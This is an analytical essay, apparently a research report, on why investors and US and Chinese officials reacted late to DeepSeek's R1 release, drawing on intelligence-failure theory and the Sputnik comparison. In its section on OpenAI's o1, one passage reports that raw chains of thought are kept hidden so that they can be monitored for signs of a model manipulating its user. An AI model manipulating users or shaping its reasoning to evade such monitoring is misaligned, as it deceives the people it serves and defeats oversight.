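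Fortune (2025) wrote on 28 January that the Trump administration, like investors, "appears to have been blindsided", but this was a journalist's inference. Trump called R1 a wake-up call "for our industries", which attributes the surprise to companies rather than to his government. David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed the AI race would be very competitive. Neither said he had been unaware of DeepSeek's progress.

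At her first briefing, eight days after the release, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, was "looking into" the implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI*. She said she had discussed them with the council earlier that day. Her remarks suggest that the government had not finished an assessment, though a press secretary might not mention one if it existed.

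Leavitt also said that the Biden administration had "sat on its hands" while China developed its AI. Axios noted that Biden had restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, complained in Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) that Biden's AI policies had "impeded" American leadership. Both accusations suited Republicans, who had taken over the White House a week earlier, and let them avoid asking what the agencies had reported.

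The military's security offices acted faster, but their concern was where users' data would go. Judging whether a Chinese company had caught up with OpenAI was not their job. The Navy banned the model on 24 January, three days before the share fall, citing potential security and ethical concerns about its origin and use. Pentagon employees had connected work computers to DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days before the department began blocking the website late on 28 January. The founder of Ask Sage, an authorised software platform, told Bloomberg that thousands of Defense Department staff were still using DeepSeek through his service, which doesn't connect them directly to China.

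### Where a warning could have failed

A warning helps only if someone collects the information, understands it, judges it important and passes it up to leaders, who then act on it. A failure at any of these steps looks much the same from outside, because in every case the leaders are unprepared.

A lack of secret intelligence can't have been the main problem, since V3 and the preview of R1 were already public. Spying might have revealed early that the finished R1 was coming and how good it was, but the intelligence agencies may have been badly placed to find this out. In Newsio (2025), Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that they concentrate on foreign governments and militaries, and that the United States had seriously expanded its spying on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology only in the previous two or three years. Still, a secret source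 inside DeepSeek would probably have provided only a few weeks' advantage over reading the V3 report.

There is better evidence that officials had trouble understanding DeepSeek's research. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on innovation policy, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that although the research was public, its impact had caught Washington off guard. He blamed a shortage of people in government who had worked on the largest models (Fist, 2025, *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). Officials therefore began with only DeepSeek's own account of what its models could do.

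The senators' remarks that week bear him out. "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" Warner asked reporters. His Republican colleague John Cornyn said someone had suggested to him that morning that China might be lying. It was reasonable to doubt the unaudited training cost, but much less reasonable to doubt the model's abilities, because R1's weights had been available for over a week and V3's for a month. A small team with enough chips could have answered Warner's question in a few days. If the government had such a team working on it, the results had not reached Warner, the vice-chair of the Intelligence Committee, or he couldn't talk about them.

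Some experts outside government already knew about DeepSeek. Amy Zegart, a specialist in technology and national security at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sat in on a meeting with Stanford computer scientists a couple of weeks after the news broke. She told her colleague Elizabeth Economy (2025), who hosts a podcast on China, that DeepSeek had surprised investors and the CIA but none of the university's AI faculty, who had been following it "for a couple of years". That timing is loose, since DeepSeek's first model was only about fifteen months old, and people often remember having been less surprised than they were. But the faculty had at least heard of the company and read its papers.

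In principle, government analysts could have telephoned these people. But according to The Cipher Brief's opinion article, intelligence staff have to get through a lot of paperwork before contacting American companies, because the agencies treat such contact as collecting foreign intelligence. An analyst who found the V3 report hard to judge may therefore have had no quick way to ask an engineer in California about it.

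The evidence of failure is strongest at the next step, judging what was important. Officials in Washington were worried about Chinese AI. In 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI that performs as well as humans. Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025) reports that the Biden administration worried the same year that Chinese spies and soldiers might adopt AI faster than their American counterparts. But officials had the Chinese state in mind, and a hedge fund's research arm that gave its models away didn't resemble that threat.

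Many of them also had a low opinion of what Chinese companies could invent. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that many people in national security still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" operation that steals other countries' technology. Someone who believed that would have seen V3 as an inferior copy. Zegart says people in Washington thought the United States was far ahead in language models, and Chau says the accepted estimate was two years. An official who believed this and came across DeepSeek's claims in December had an easy reason to dismiss them.

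Some senior officials had heard a much smaller estimate of the lead. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with the military and intelligence agencies, said at a conference in June 2025 that her team had spoken to officials at the National Security Council and the Department of Energy before the company released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Her team told them that OpenAI thought it was four to six months ahead of its competitors (The Washington Times, 2025). R1 arrived just over four months after o1-preview. The officials had been told roughly when to expect a rival, but neither they nor OpenAI expected it to be Chinese. Mulligan called this a "jarring moment" for OpenAI, its competitors and the government.

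Mulligan's job is to bring OpenAI closer to government customers, and fear of China helps with that. But she was also admitting that her own company had misjudged who its rivals were, which does little to promote it. Her story is somewhat at odds with one that Economy told in the podcast. At a meeting in southern California, Economy found that representatives of American AI companies "were not at all surprised", having tracked DeepSeek for a while.

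Both women could be right. Buchanan may have followed DeepSeek for a year and respected its engineers, yet still assumed that Google or Anthropic would be the first to reproduce OpenAI's breakthrough. If the laboratories' own staff assumed this, it would be odd to expect better of a White House adviser.

Outsiders know least about how warnings were passed up to leaders. Chip Usher, who directs intelligence work at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, told The Cipher Brief that he would "hazard a guess" that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as being close to a breakthrough. He said he had not seen their reports and was judging from how markets and policymakers reacted. The Cipher Brief's opinion article likewise bases its inference on the surprise that officials in both administrations professed, but does not name them.

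That inference is weaker than it looks, because leaders sometimes ignore a warning, or claim surprise because it's easier than explaining why they did nothing. A paragraph in a mid-2024 briefing about a Chinese start-up with a good coding model would technically count as a warning, but it wouldn't have prepared anyone for what happened in January. Zegart said the CIA was among those surprised but didn't explain how she knew.

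Warner is the best witness here, because his committee sees classified reports. He later said that the intelligence community was "caught off guard", as Mint reported in August 2025. He had a motive to say so, since he wanted more spying on Chinese technology companies, and he also used the phrase about an advanced chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But the admission reflects badly on agencies that he helps to oversee, and if they had sent his committee a clear warning about DeepSeek, he would have had good reason to mention it. His statement therefore makes it likely that the agencies gave no strong warning, at least to Congress. It doesn't show what a few people in Biden's White House knew.

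It is unclear whether leaders would have acted on a warning. The main American policy against Chinese AI, export controls on chips, was already in place, and DeepSeek had bought most of its training chips before the government closed the gaps in those controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that the company's success partly reflects failures in how the government first carried out the controls. If Buchanan's colleagues were watching from November 2023, they began about a month after the revision that stopped sales of the H800. A warning based on V3 would have given the government 25 days to respond, during the Christmas period and at the end of a presidency.

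DeepSeek had received wide publicity by February 2025, but Congress still couldn't settle on a response. John Moolenaar, a Republican in the House, called for stronger export controls, while Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off cooperation with China on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*. NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* reports in its full title that no one could agree on what to do. Better notice in December would probably have made for a calmer week in January, but it is less clear that it would have changed policy.

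### What officials in Beijing knew

Chinese leaders had noticed DeepSeek by 20 January 2025. That afternoon, hours after releasing R1, Liang spoke at a symposium led by Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government. He was the only person there from a company that makes large language models. The eight other speakers included a banker, a gymnast and an expert on the preservation of ancient books.

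The meeting was one of the consultations Li holds to collect comments on the draft of the government's annual work report, and was not about AI. A short notice in China Daily's *Political Lens* (2025) the next day named none of the guests. Because a premier's office doesn't invite speakers at a few hours' notice, officials must have chosen Liang before R1 was public, either for V3 or the earlier models or because they had advance word of R1.

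The choice was a change from January 2024, when the guests at a similar meeting included Robin Li of Baidu, a much bigger company, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*. In the newsletter's view, DeepSeek had "flown under the radar domestically" until the invitation, which marked when policymakers at the highest level officially took notice.

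Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing* (2025) said instead that connections to the government might explain DeepSeek's rapid rise. Apart from the symposium, its main evidence was that the authorities had listed a High-Flyer business as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, took this to suggest support "at the highest level".

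The listing is too common to suggest that. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*, 13,191 companies in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, received the certificate in 2023. The certificate makes a company eligible for tax breaks and other help. A High-Flyer business received one in 2020, before DeepSeek existed. That year, 8,463 companies in the province received one.

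By the Jamestown Foundation's own counts, an analyst who followed the certificates would have had thousands of other companies to investigate. This makes the certificates hard to accept as an early sign of DeepSeek's success, although the foundation thinks official recognition was one of several signs from which outsiders might have predicted it.

A better sign of early official contact is that DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of thirty "main drafting units" for a national standard on automated decisions that use personal data. Someone in the standards administration therefore knew of the company, but work on that subject is not evidence that anyone thought it could match OpenAI. The plan for the standard is dated March 2023, two months before the Beijing company was founded, so officials presumably added its name later. Rumours that the Chinese Academy of Sciences was secretly behind DeepSeek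 seem to have started from little more than a neighbouring address, and the foundation found nothing to confirm them.

Local and technical officials in China had dealt with DeepSeek or its parent for some time, much as American specialists had. There is no good evidence that China's top leaders paid attention before the turn of the year. Zegart suspects that Beijing also believed the United States was far ahead. If she is right, China's leaders were also late to discover that the American lead was smaller than they had thought, though they did so a little earlier than Washington.

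Allen, the researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has argued that DeepSeek released R1 on inauguration day deliberately. He said the Chinese government wanted that timing and the message that export controls don't work and America no longer leads in AI. This is possible, but his evidence was that the dates coincided. Moonshot announced its own reasoning model on the same day, 20 January, and Liang was due at the symposium that afternoon. China's long New Year holiday began about a week later, which gave any Chinese company a reason to publish before it. The date was also a poor choice for getting Washington's attention, since the inauguration filled the news there and officials took a week to respond.

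Public recognition in China then came quickly. On 22 January, while Nvidia's shares were still rising, the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) described the company as a rising star. Governments worldwide had heard of DeepSeek by 17 February, when, as Fortune reported, Liang attended a symposium that President Xi Jinping held for leading entrepreneurs, alongside the heads of Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

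## Concealment, inattention and misjudgment as explanations

Investors and officials both reacted late to DeepSeek, although it had published most of what they needed to know. Military historians have written extensively about this problem, because governments have often had good warning of an attack and still been unprepared. Their theories don't transfer perfectly, since an attacker tries to hide its plans and DeepSeek was giving its models away, but they explain the surprise better than the idea that nobody was paying attention.

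### How governments miss what they know

The classic case is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argued that the government was still caught out because it had too many reports. Those that pointed to the attack, which she called signals, arrived among many more that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere, which she called noise. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows what to look for.

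The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, thought skill in reading signals mattered less than what people were prepared to imagine. He warned of a "poverty of expectations", in which a government worries about a few familiar dangers and neglects others.

The political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders. He argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that analysts usually find the relevant facts, but that people in authority often dismiss correct estimates. In *Surprise Attack*, he later applied the argument to the Korean War, three Arab-Israeli conflicts and other cases.

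One of his examples shows how a sensible leader can come to ignore a true warning. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an Arab attack was likely, but none came. By October, when Egypt and Syria were about to attack, the chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility over the false alarm and could no longer win arguments with his intelligence officers.

Wohlstetter's theory implies that people had the facts about DeepSeek but couldn't tell that they mattered, whereas Betts's implies that someone did see that they mattered and told the people in charge, who weren't convinced.

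Under both theories, warning signs would have existed. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) takes from Betts the proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a serious failure. So knowing that DeepSeek's groundwork was public doesn't tell us much about why people were surprised. Setting out what each explanation predicts is more helpful.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
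|---|---|
| Concealment: DeepSeek hid its progress | Little was public before 20 January, specialists were as surprised as everyone else, and the shock came as soon as the secret was out |
| Inattention: outsiders did not look | People further from the field noticed later, and old facts had a new effect once they were widely publicised |
| Low expectations: outsiders assumed that China could only imitate | People saw the evidence and discounted it because of where it came from |
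| Misreading: outsiders got the facts wrong | The reaction rested on particular errors |
| Real news: the release on 20 January contained something new | Specialists changed their minds that day, and the reaction began then |

### Did DeepSeek hide its progress?

DeepSeek withheld some information, such as the details behind its November preview. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also avoided publicity. He had given only two media interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, according to a late January 2025 Reuters story that Fidelity carried as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

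But he revealed a lot in those two interviews. When the first appeared, in May 2023, High-Flyer had just chosen the name DeepSeek for its new laboratory. Yu (2023) reported in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the company wanted to build human-level AI and would go beyond copying ChatGPT.

The second interview, from July 2024, is more striking because Liang came close to describing R1-Zero six months before DeepSeek released it. In the translation that ChinaTalk published that November, he called mathematics and programming natural testing grounds for human-level AI. Like Go, he said, they are "closed, verifiable systems" in which a model might teach itself to a high level. Still, a reader would have needed some luck to spot the hint, because Liang named two other directions in the same answer (natural language, and models that can handle images and the physical world).

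He also told Waves that DeepSeek would not stop releasing its models openly, and that secrecy gives a company only temporary protection from competitors.

Even DeepSeek's supply of chips was partly public, so any chips it hid would have been in addition to those already reported. An article on the investment site Longport cites a report by the Chinese broker Guosheng Securities that listed High-Flyer among six companies in China with more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

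Sources disagree about how many papers DeepSeek published. A Hoover Institution study of its staff counts five between January 2024 and February 2025, with more than 200 named authors. The consultant Angelo Calvello, writing in Institutional Investor, counts more than ten before January 2025. Either number is hard to reconcile with a policy of secrecy, as is naming researchers whom rivals could then try to hire.

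Timing is a bigger problem for the concealment explanation. Whatever DeepSeek had been hiding about R1's abilities became public on 20 January, but most people took another week to react. Concealment explains why outsiders couldn't know R1's scores or full training method in advance, but not why the reaction was delayed.

### Who noticed in 2024

Chip analysts were the first outside China to clearly take notice of DeepSeek. On 7 May 2024, the date Epoch AI gives for the release of DeepSeek-V2, Patel and Nishball (2024) published *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, whose subtitle listed DeepSeek beside Meta, Google and Anthropic. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells research to the finance industry, so at least some professional investors had probably come across the name more than eight months before they sold their shares. Waves also reported that SemiAnalysis's chief analyst thought the V2 paper might be the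 best of the year.

Six days later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a weekly newsletter on AI research, covered V2 in *Import AI 372*. Clark (2024) called it "a really good model", explained its method for shrinking the KV cache, and noted that it beat Meta's Llama 3 70B on mathematics by 43.6% to 42.2%. He also wrote that "Made in China will be a thing for AI models", as it already was for electric cars and drones, and that the paper showed that the team deeply understood how to train ambitious models.

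This was a good but fairly mild forecast. V2's lead over Llama was 1.4 points, and Clark concluded more broadly that China had many talented teams. The same issue covered a simulated hospital staffed by AI agents, robots that play football and a not very effective attack on chatbots. A reader that week would have had no particular reason to remember DeepSeek over the other topics.

Chinese companies took DeepSeek more seriously. According to Waves, V2 cost users 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu AI cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance then cut the price of its best model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent also cut prices. Liang said he had not expected any of this. The companies' reaction is the strongest evidence from 2024 that DeepSeek had done something important, because they gave up income,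 which a rival praising DeepSeek in a newsletter would not have to do.

The press was reporting DeepSeek's low costs by the middle of 2024. As Calvello points out, Andrew Carr, chief scientist at the American animation start-up Cartwheel, told the Financial Times that V2's architecture was "very unique" and that it performed about as well as leading American models at a lower cost. In June, Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg column on DeepSeek's second coding model reported the developers' claim that it beat competitors "at a fraction of the cost", despite American restrictions on chips. Low cost and strong performance despite those restrictions were the two facts that frightened investors in January 2025.

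Programmers who used open models knew DeepSeek well. Calvello quotes a Reddit user who had relied on its coding models "pretty much since they dropped". *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), posted on another forum, mentioned DeepSeek's new coding model, but with a half-apology for raising a "very niche technical discussion" with people who preferred to talk about policy.

V3 got more attention. On the day DeepSeek released it, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with a very large following on X, marvelled that the company had trained a model of that quality on "a joke of a budget" and gave the number of chips and the $6 million figure.

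In 2024, chip analysts, AI engineers, Chinese competitors and a few China specialists noticed DeepSeek, but the general public did not. Most of those who noticed it stressed its low costs. Four days after the share fall, Patel and colleagues wrote that they had been talking about DeepSeek for months and that the wider American public "has not cared". This is what we would expect if inattention explains the surprise. Bluesky data from late January show the same order on a scale of days, with AI researchers starting to post before economists did.

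### Should everyone have seen it coming?

Calvello thinks R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard". He cites the papers, the newspaper articles and DeepSeek's presence on X and YouTube since October 2023. He adds that people whose jobs depend on AI have a duty to look, because AI companies monitor each other's publications and equity analysts are supposed to study the research behind the shares they recommend.

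Calvello gives three reasons why DeepSeek-R1 still came as a surprise. Americans assumed their lead was too large to lose. They believed money would protect the leading companies, and Calvello cites an AI chief executive who reportedly said at a private dinner that his advantage was the billions he had raised. They also overestimated how much the chip restrictions would hold China back.

Calvello's argument is open to the objection of hindsight, because it begins with the company that succeeded and works back through what people had written about it. Someone in mid-2024 would have had to pick DeepSeek from among many competitors. Waves counted seven Chinese start-ups building large models, not including giants such as Alibaba. V2 was a strong model, but others ranked higher. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V2 (MoE-236B, May 2024)* places it sixth of the 54 models it was tracking at the time.

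Some of Calvello's evidence is noise in Wohlstetter's sense. He quotes an obscure blog that in mid-2024 called DeepSeek a "game-changer" that would help shape the future of AI. People write this about almost every AI company, and a reader who took such praise seriously would have been wrong nearly every time.

Betts recounts in a footnote that a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950 reputedly said that worried colleagues predicted war every year, that he always told them they were mistaken, and that he "was only wrong twice". Judging by Nvidia's share price, an investor who ignored every Chinese AI release of 2023 and 2024 had likewise made the right decision each time until 27 January 2025.

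The objection is weaker than it first looks, however, because hardly anyone needed to pick the winner. Suppose each of the seven start-ups had a 10% chance of matching a leading American reasoning model by the end of January 2025. Anyone who bet on DeepSeek in particular would probably have lost. But if the seven chances were independent, the probability that at least one company would succeed was:

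$$1 - 0.9^{7} \approx 0.52$$

The chances weren't independent, because the same chip restrictions applied to all seven companies, so the true figure would be somewhat lower. Still, an owner of Nvidia shares or an official in charge of export controls cared mainly about whether any Chinese company would do it. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, three other Chinese laboratories announced models just before the Lunar New Year that they said could match o1.

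Calvello is therefore right about the general danger but too harsh about this case. The 2024 coverage gave good grounds to expect a cheap, strong Chinese model, but much weaker grounds to expect one that could reason like o1, which OpenAI didn't preview until September.

### Did people assume that China could only imitate?

When Waves asked Liang why V2 had surprised Silicon Valley, he replied that its innovations were quite ordinary by American standards. People were surprised, he said, because a Chinese company had joined in as an innovator when most Chinese companies were used to following.

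Northridge makes a similar point about 1941 in a CIA essay, also called *Pearl Harbor*, on how national stereotypes and wishful thinking can distort an intelligence officer's views. An analyst who believes a country is incapable of something has no reason to look for signs of it. The Japan Times blamed R1's reception on American "tech exceptionalism" and the xenophobia behind it.

Xenophobia can't be the whole explanation, because many people in China believed the same thing. Liang said that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and technology companies all thought the gap was too big and chose to build applications instead. Waves described a common view that Americans invent things and the Chinese find uses for them.

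The belief that China was behind also had some basis in fact. In July 2024 Liang, DeepSeek's own founder, estimated that even the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best in the world to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to the design and training of the models and another factor of two to less efficient use of data.

One reader of the ChinaTalk translation of Liang's interview explained in a comment why he had misjudged Chinese AI. In October 2023 he had said that China would lag for a while, partly because its companies had to put so much effort into complying with regulations, and partly because its entrepreneurs didn't seem driven to build world-leading models. He had never doubted that Chinese engineers could catch up. He acknowledged that his information was out of date by the time he read the interview. Most people who had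 formed a view of Chinese AI in 2023 had no similar prompt to revise it.

Comparing R1 with Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking helps show how much nationality mattered. Google's reasoning model was cheaper than R1 and came out a month earlier, but it attracted hardly any attention. Patel and colleagues suggested that this was partly because of poor marketing and partly because R1 was "a Chinese surprise".

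If they're right, DeepSeek's nationality made the eventual reaction bigger. But the same case is evidence against prejudice as the cause of the delay, because the public ignored an American company's cheap reasoning model just as thoroughly.

Some of the mistaken assumptions had little to do with China. *Deep Impact*, an article critical of the AI industry in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, attributes the technology giants' surprise to their belief that better AI would always need bigger models and more expensive chips. Someone who believed that would have been just as surprised by a cheap model from Paris or Toronto.

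### What people misread

The biggest error was the confusion over V3's training cost, an easy mistake to make. Even Calvello, who argues that nobody should have been surprised, writes that DeepSeek claims to have developed its models "using just $6 million worth of computing power".

Some earlier coverage had mistakenly exaggerated what DeepSeek could do. In November 2024 ChinaTalk introduced it as a company whose latest R1 model had beaten OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning benchmarks. Only a preview of R1 existed then, and DeepSeek had compared it with o1-preview. A technology blog post, ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024), repeated ChinaTalk's claim on 31 December.

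The "allegedly" was fair. A sceptic who read the post on New Year's Eve would have been right to doubt that DeepSeek had beaten o1, though the finished R1 was only three weeks away. When enthusiasts announce a result early, the real one becomes easier to dismiss, which resembles Elazar's problem in 1973 on a much smaller scale.

Misreading of the cost figure strongly shaped the reaction but poorly explains the delay. The figure had been available since 26 December, but people could misread it only after they had seen it.

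Even experts who had read the material disagreed about what it meant for policy. When Froman (2025), the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asked the council's fellows for their views at the end of that week, Rush Doshi described two camps. One thought DeepSeek had relied on a hidden supply of advanced chips, so export controls still mattered, while the other thought it had found ways around the shortage, so the controls were a mistake. Much of that dispute was about how many chips DeepSeek had, which readers couldn't determine from its papers.

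### What was new on 20 January

R1 did contain news. *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025) calls it the first publicly released model to match OpenAI's reasoning behaviour, and the simplicity of its training recipe was also news.

Specialists reacted to this quickly, as the Berkeley replication shows. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the fellows Froman consulted, had dinner with machine-learning scientists on 27 January, the day of the share fall, and found them excited. The academics among them had ideas but no money to test them, and they hoped that DeepSeek's efficiency would "put them back in the game".

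So the people who could judge the news acted when it came out. For everyone else, R1's release mattered mostly because it led to tests, replications, essays and an app at the top of the chart, which eventually brought DeepSeek to their notice.

### Sputnik

Many commentators compared R1 with Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The comparison is more apt than it seems in one respect, because Soviet plans to launch a satellite were also public beforehand.

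The United States announced in July 1955 that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. The Soviet Union announced its own plans within days. In the spring of 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could put up a satellite before the end of the year. That summer, a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs published the approximate frequencies to listen on. The American public still reacted with alarm when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October.

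The reassuring facts were secret in both cases. U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union had given President Eisenhower evidence that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons, but he couldn't tell the public about it. In January 2025 the best evidence that DeepSeek's costs were close to the industry's normal trend was in the private accounts of American laboratories. People were shocked even though the plans had been published, because they had no way to judge what the plans meant.

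Sputnik also shows that public shock is poor evidence that a government was unaware. In 1957 the US government had a forecast of the launch, but newspapers were still full of alarm. Likewise, the uproar over R1 is not evidence of what intelligence agencies had written about DeepSeek.

The likeness fails on several points, most importantly on who was ahead. The Soviet Union did something nobody had done before, whereas DeepSeek matched what OpenAI had done a few months earlier. Fist, the think-tank researcher who testified to Congress in April 2025, compared V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put DeepSeek's most impressive work about eight months behind the best American models. The gap was shorter for reasoning, since R1 came out four months after o1-preview.

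The Soviet Union had also built its satellite and rocket with its own technology, in near-total secrecy. DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips, built on American research, and released R1 for anyone to download, including competitors and people who were worried about it. In 1957 the rocket was the frightening part, because one that could put an 84-kilogram object into orbit might also carry a warhead to the United States, and no American outside the intelligence agencies could inspect it.

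The surprise over R1 also spread more slowly than the surprise over Sputnik. Sputnik was front-page news around the world by the next morning. Its launch was a single, easily understood event, and radio amateurs could hear the satellite as it passed overhead. R1 arrived as a technical paper and a large file, with a table of scores that most people could not interpret. The closest equivalent to Sputnik's radio signal was the DeepSeek app reaching the top of the American chart a week later.

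### Which explanation fits which part

Inattention best explains the week's delay. R1's weights, price and test results were the same on 27 January as on the 20th, and the people who reacted early already followed the field. The case for inattention is less clear in the months before 20 January. DeepSeek was then one of several good Chinese laboratories, and its admirers sometimes overstated its results, so a busy investor could reasonably have ignored it. That was harder to justify after V3, because Karpathy had posted the cost figure on X, where people who followed AI would have seen it.

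Inattention doesn't explain why the reaction was so large, because people can notice a fact late without panicking about it. The size of the reaction came mostly from misreading the training cost. The silence over Google's model suggests that DeepSeek's nationality added to the shock. The smaller fall in Nvidia's shares after Kimi K3 also supports this explanation, though nobody can say how much of the difference came from cost and how much from familiarity.

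Unlike investors, officials were watching China closely, but mainly for threats from the state. Schelling's "poverty of expectations" explains their surprise better than inattention does. A shortage of technical staff made the problem worse, because officials who expected little of DeepSeek had few colleagues who could run its models and show them they were wrong.

Betts's theory applies only if leaders received a clear warning and dismissed it. There is no public evidence that this happened, and Senator Warner's later statements suggest that Congress, at least, got no such warning. The agencies' reports are still secret, so the theory could still be right. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures. Biden's White House is a good example of why, since it seems to have spotted DeepSeek early without expecting it to catch up with OpenAI.

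## What the episode shows about keeping a lead secret

The lead that was kept secret in this episode was OpenAI's. In September 2024 it had a way of training models to reason that nobody else had shown to work. By January 2025 DeepSeek had one too, and it published most of what it knew. Whether this means an AI company can't keep a lead secret for long depends on how DeepSeek caught up, and on how many other leads outsiders have never heard about.

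### What OpenAI hid and what it gave away

Most of what outsiders knew about o1 came from its launch post, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI gave a safety reason for showing customers only a summary of the chain of thought: it wanted to be able to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That works only if the model hasn't been trained to make its reasoning presentable, and OpenAI didn't want to show users reasoning it hadn't cleaned up. It also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed.

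| Subject | What OpenAI published | What it kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | That it used large-scale RL on the chain of thought | How it rewarded the model, and on which questions |
| Reasoning | A few sample chains of thought from o1-preview | The raw chain of thought behind customers' answers |
| Computing | Charts of scores rising with more computing | The actual amounts |
| Results | Scores for o1-preview and the full o1 | The full o1, until December |

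Rivals could learn a lot from the half that OpenAI published. One chart showed o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, rising smoothly with the computing used in training, and another showed it rising smoothly with the computing used to answer. A laboratory that had got a small gain from a small RL run now had good reason to think that a bigger run would bring a larger gain. OpenAI also called its training "highly data-efficient", a hint that rivals might not need an enormous collection of problems. R1 later needed fewer than 100,000 reasoning questions.

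The full o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with a single attempt at each, and 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers to each problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. Readers looking for o1's secret might well have wrongly concluded that it was the scoring function.

### How long the lead lasted

DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, or a little over four months. Before launching o1-preview, OpenAI had told American officials that it was four to six months ahead, so R1 arrived near the short end of that range. The Washington Times puts the gap at five months, perhaps counting from the briefing. By either count, OpenAI's estimate was good.

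The 69-day and 130-day lags refer to different achievements. In September OpenAI reported 44.6% on AIME for o1-preview, which customers could use immediately, and 74.4% for the full o1, which they couldn't use yet. DeepSeek's November preview competed with o1-preview, and R1 competed with the full o1. Counting from the full o1's release in December cuts R1's lag to about six weeks, but that seems unfair to OpenAI, which had shown in September what the model could do.

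The 130 days are only the time DeepSeek took to match what OpenAI had announced in September. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a successor, o3, and reported a score of 96.7% on AIME, but it didn't release the full model until April 2025. So when R1 came out, it was about as good at mathematics as the best model OpenAI was selling, but well behind o3.

### Knowing that it can be done

A research team that fails has to decide whether the idea is bad or the attempt was. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that some training idea works at all. Even if it does work, any single attempt fails three times out of four, because of a bug, a weak base model or a badly chosen setting. After three failures, the laboratory should put the chance that the idea works at:

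$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75^3}{0.2 \times 0.75^3 + 0.8} \approx 0.095$$

With the odds below 10%, giving the chips to another project would be sensible. A laboratory that has seen a rival succeed knows the idea works, so it blames the three failures on its own mistakes and keeps trying. After eight attempts, it has a 90% chance of having succeeded at least once. The numbers are made up, but an announcement with no technical detail can still speed up a competitor in this way.

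DeepSeek reports that it tried step-by-step scoring and tree search, ran into trouble with both, and kept going until the simplest method worked. Moonshot, the other Chinese company that announced a model at o1's level on 20 January, had reached a similar method in the same 130 days.

Some of this would have happened without OpenAI's announcement, because DeepSeek's work was already under way. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1-preview, and Liang Wenfeng had hinted at a similar idea in July 2024. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken without the announcement.

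### Did DeepSeek copy o1?

American officials and companies have favoured a less flattering explanation, that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

On Fox News in late January 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model, but he didn't describe it. When Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, asked OpenAI for the evidence, the company declined to give details. OpenAI's wording was more cautious than Sacks's. According to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), OpenAI said that groups in China were trying to replicate American models by distillation and other means, and that it was reviewing the signs.

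That same week Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek in a post on X and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no obvious motive to flatter a competitor, so the post is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's researchers thought the reasoning method was DeepSeek's own work.

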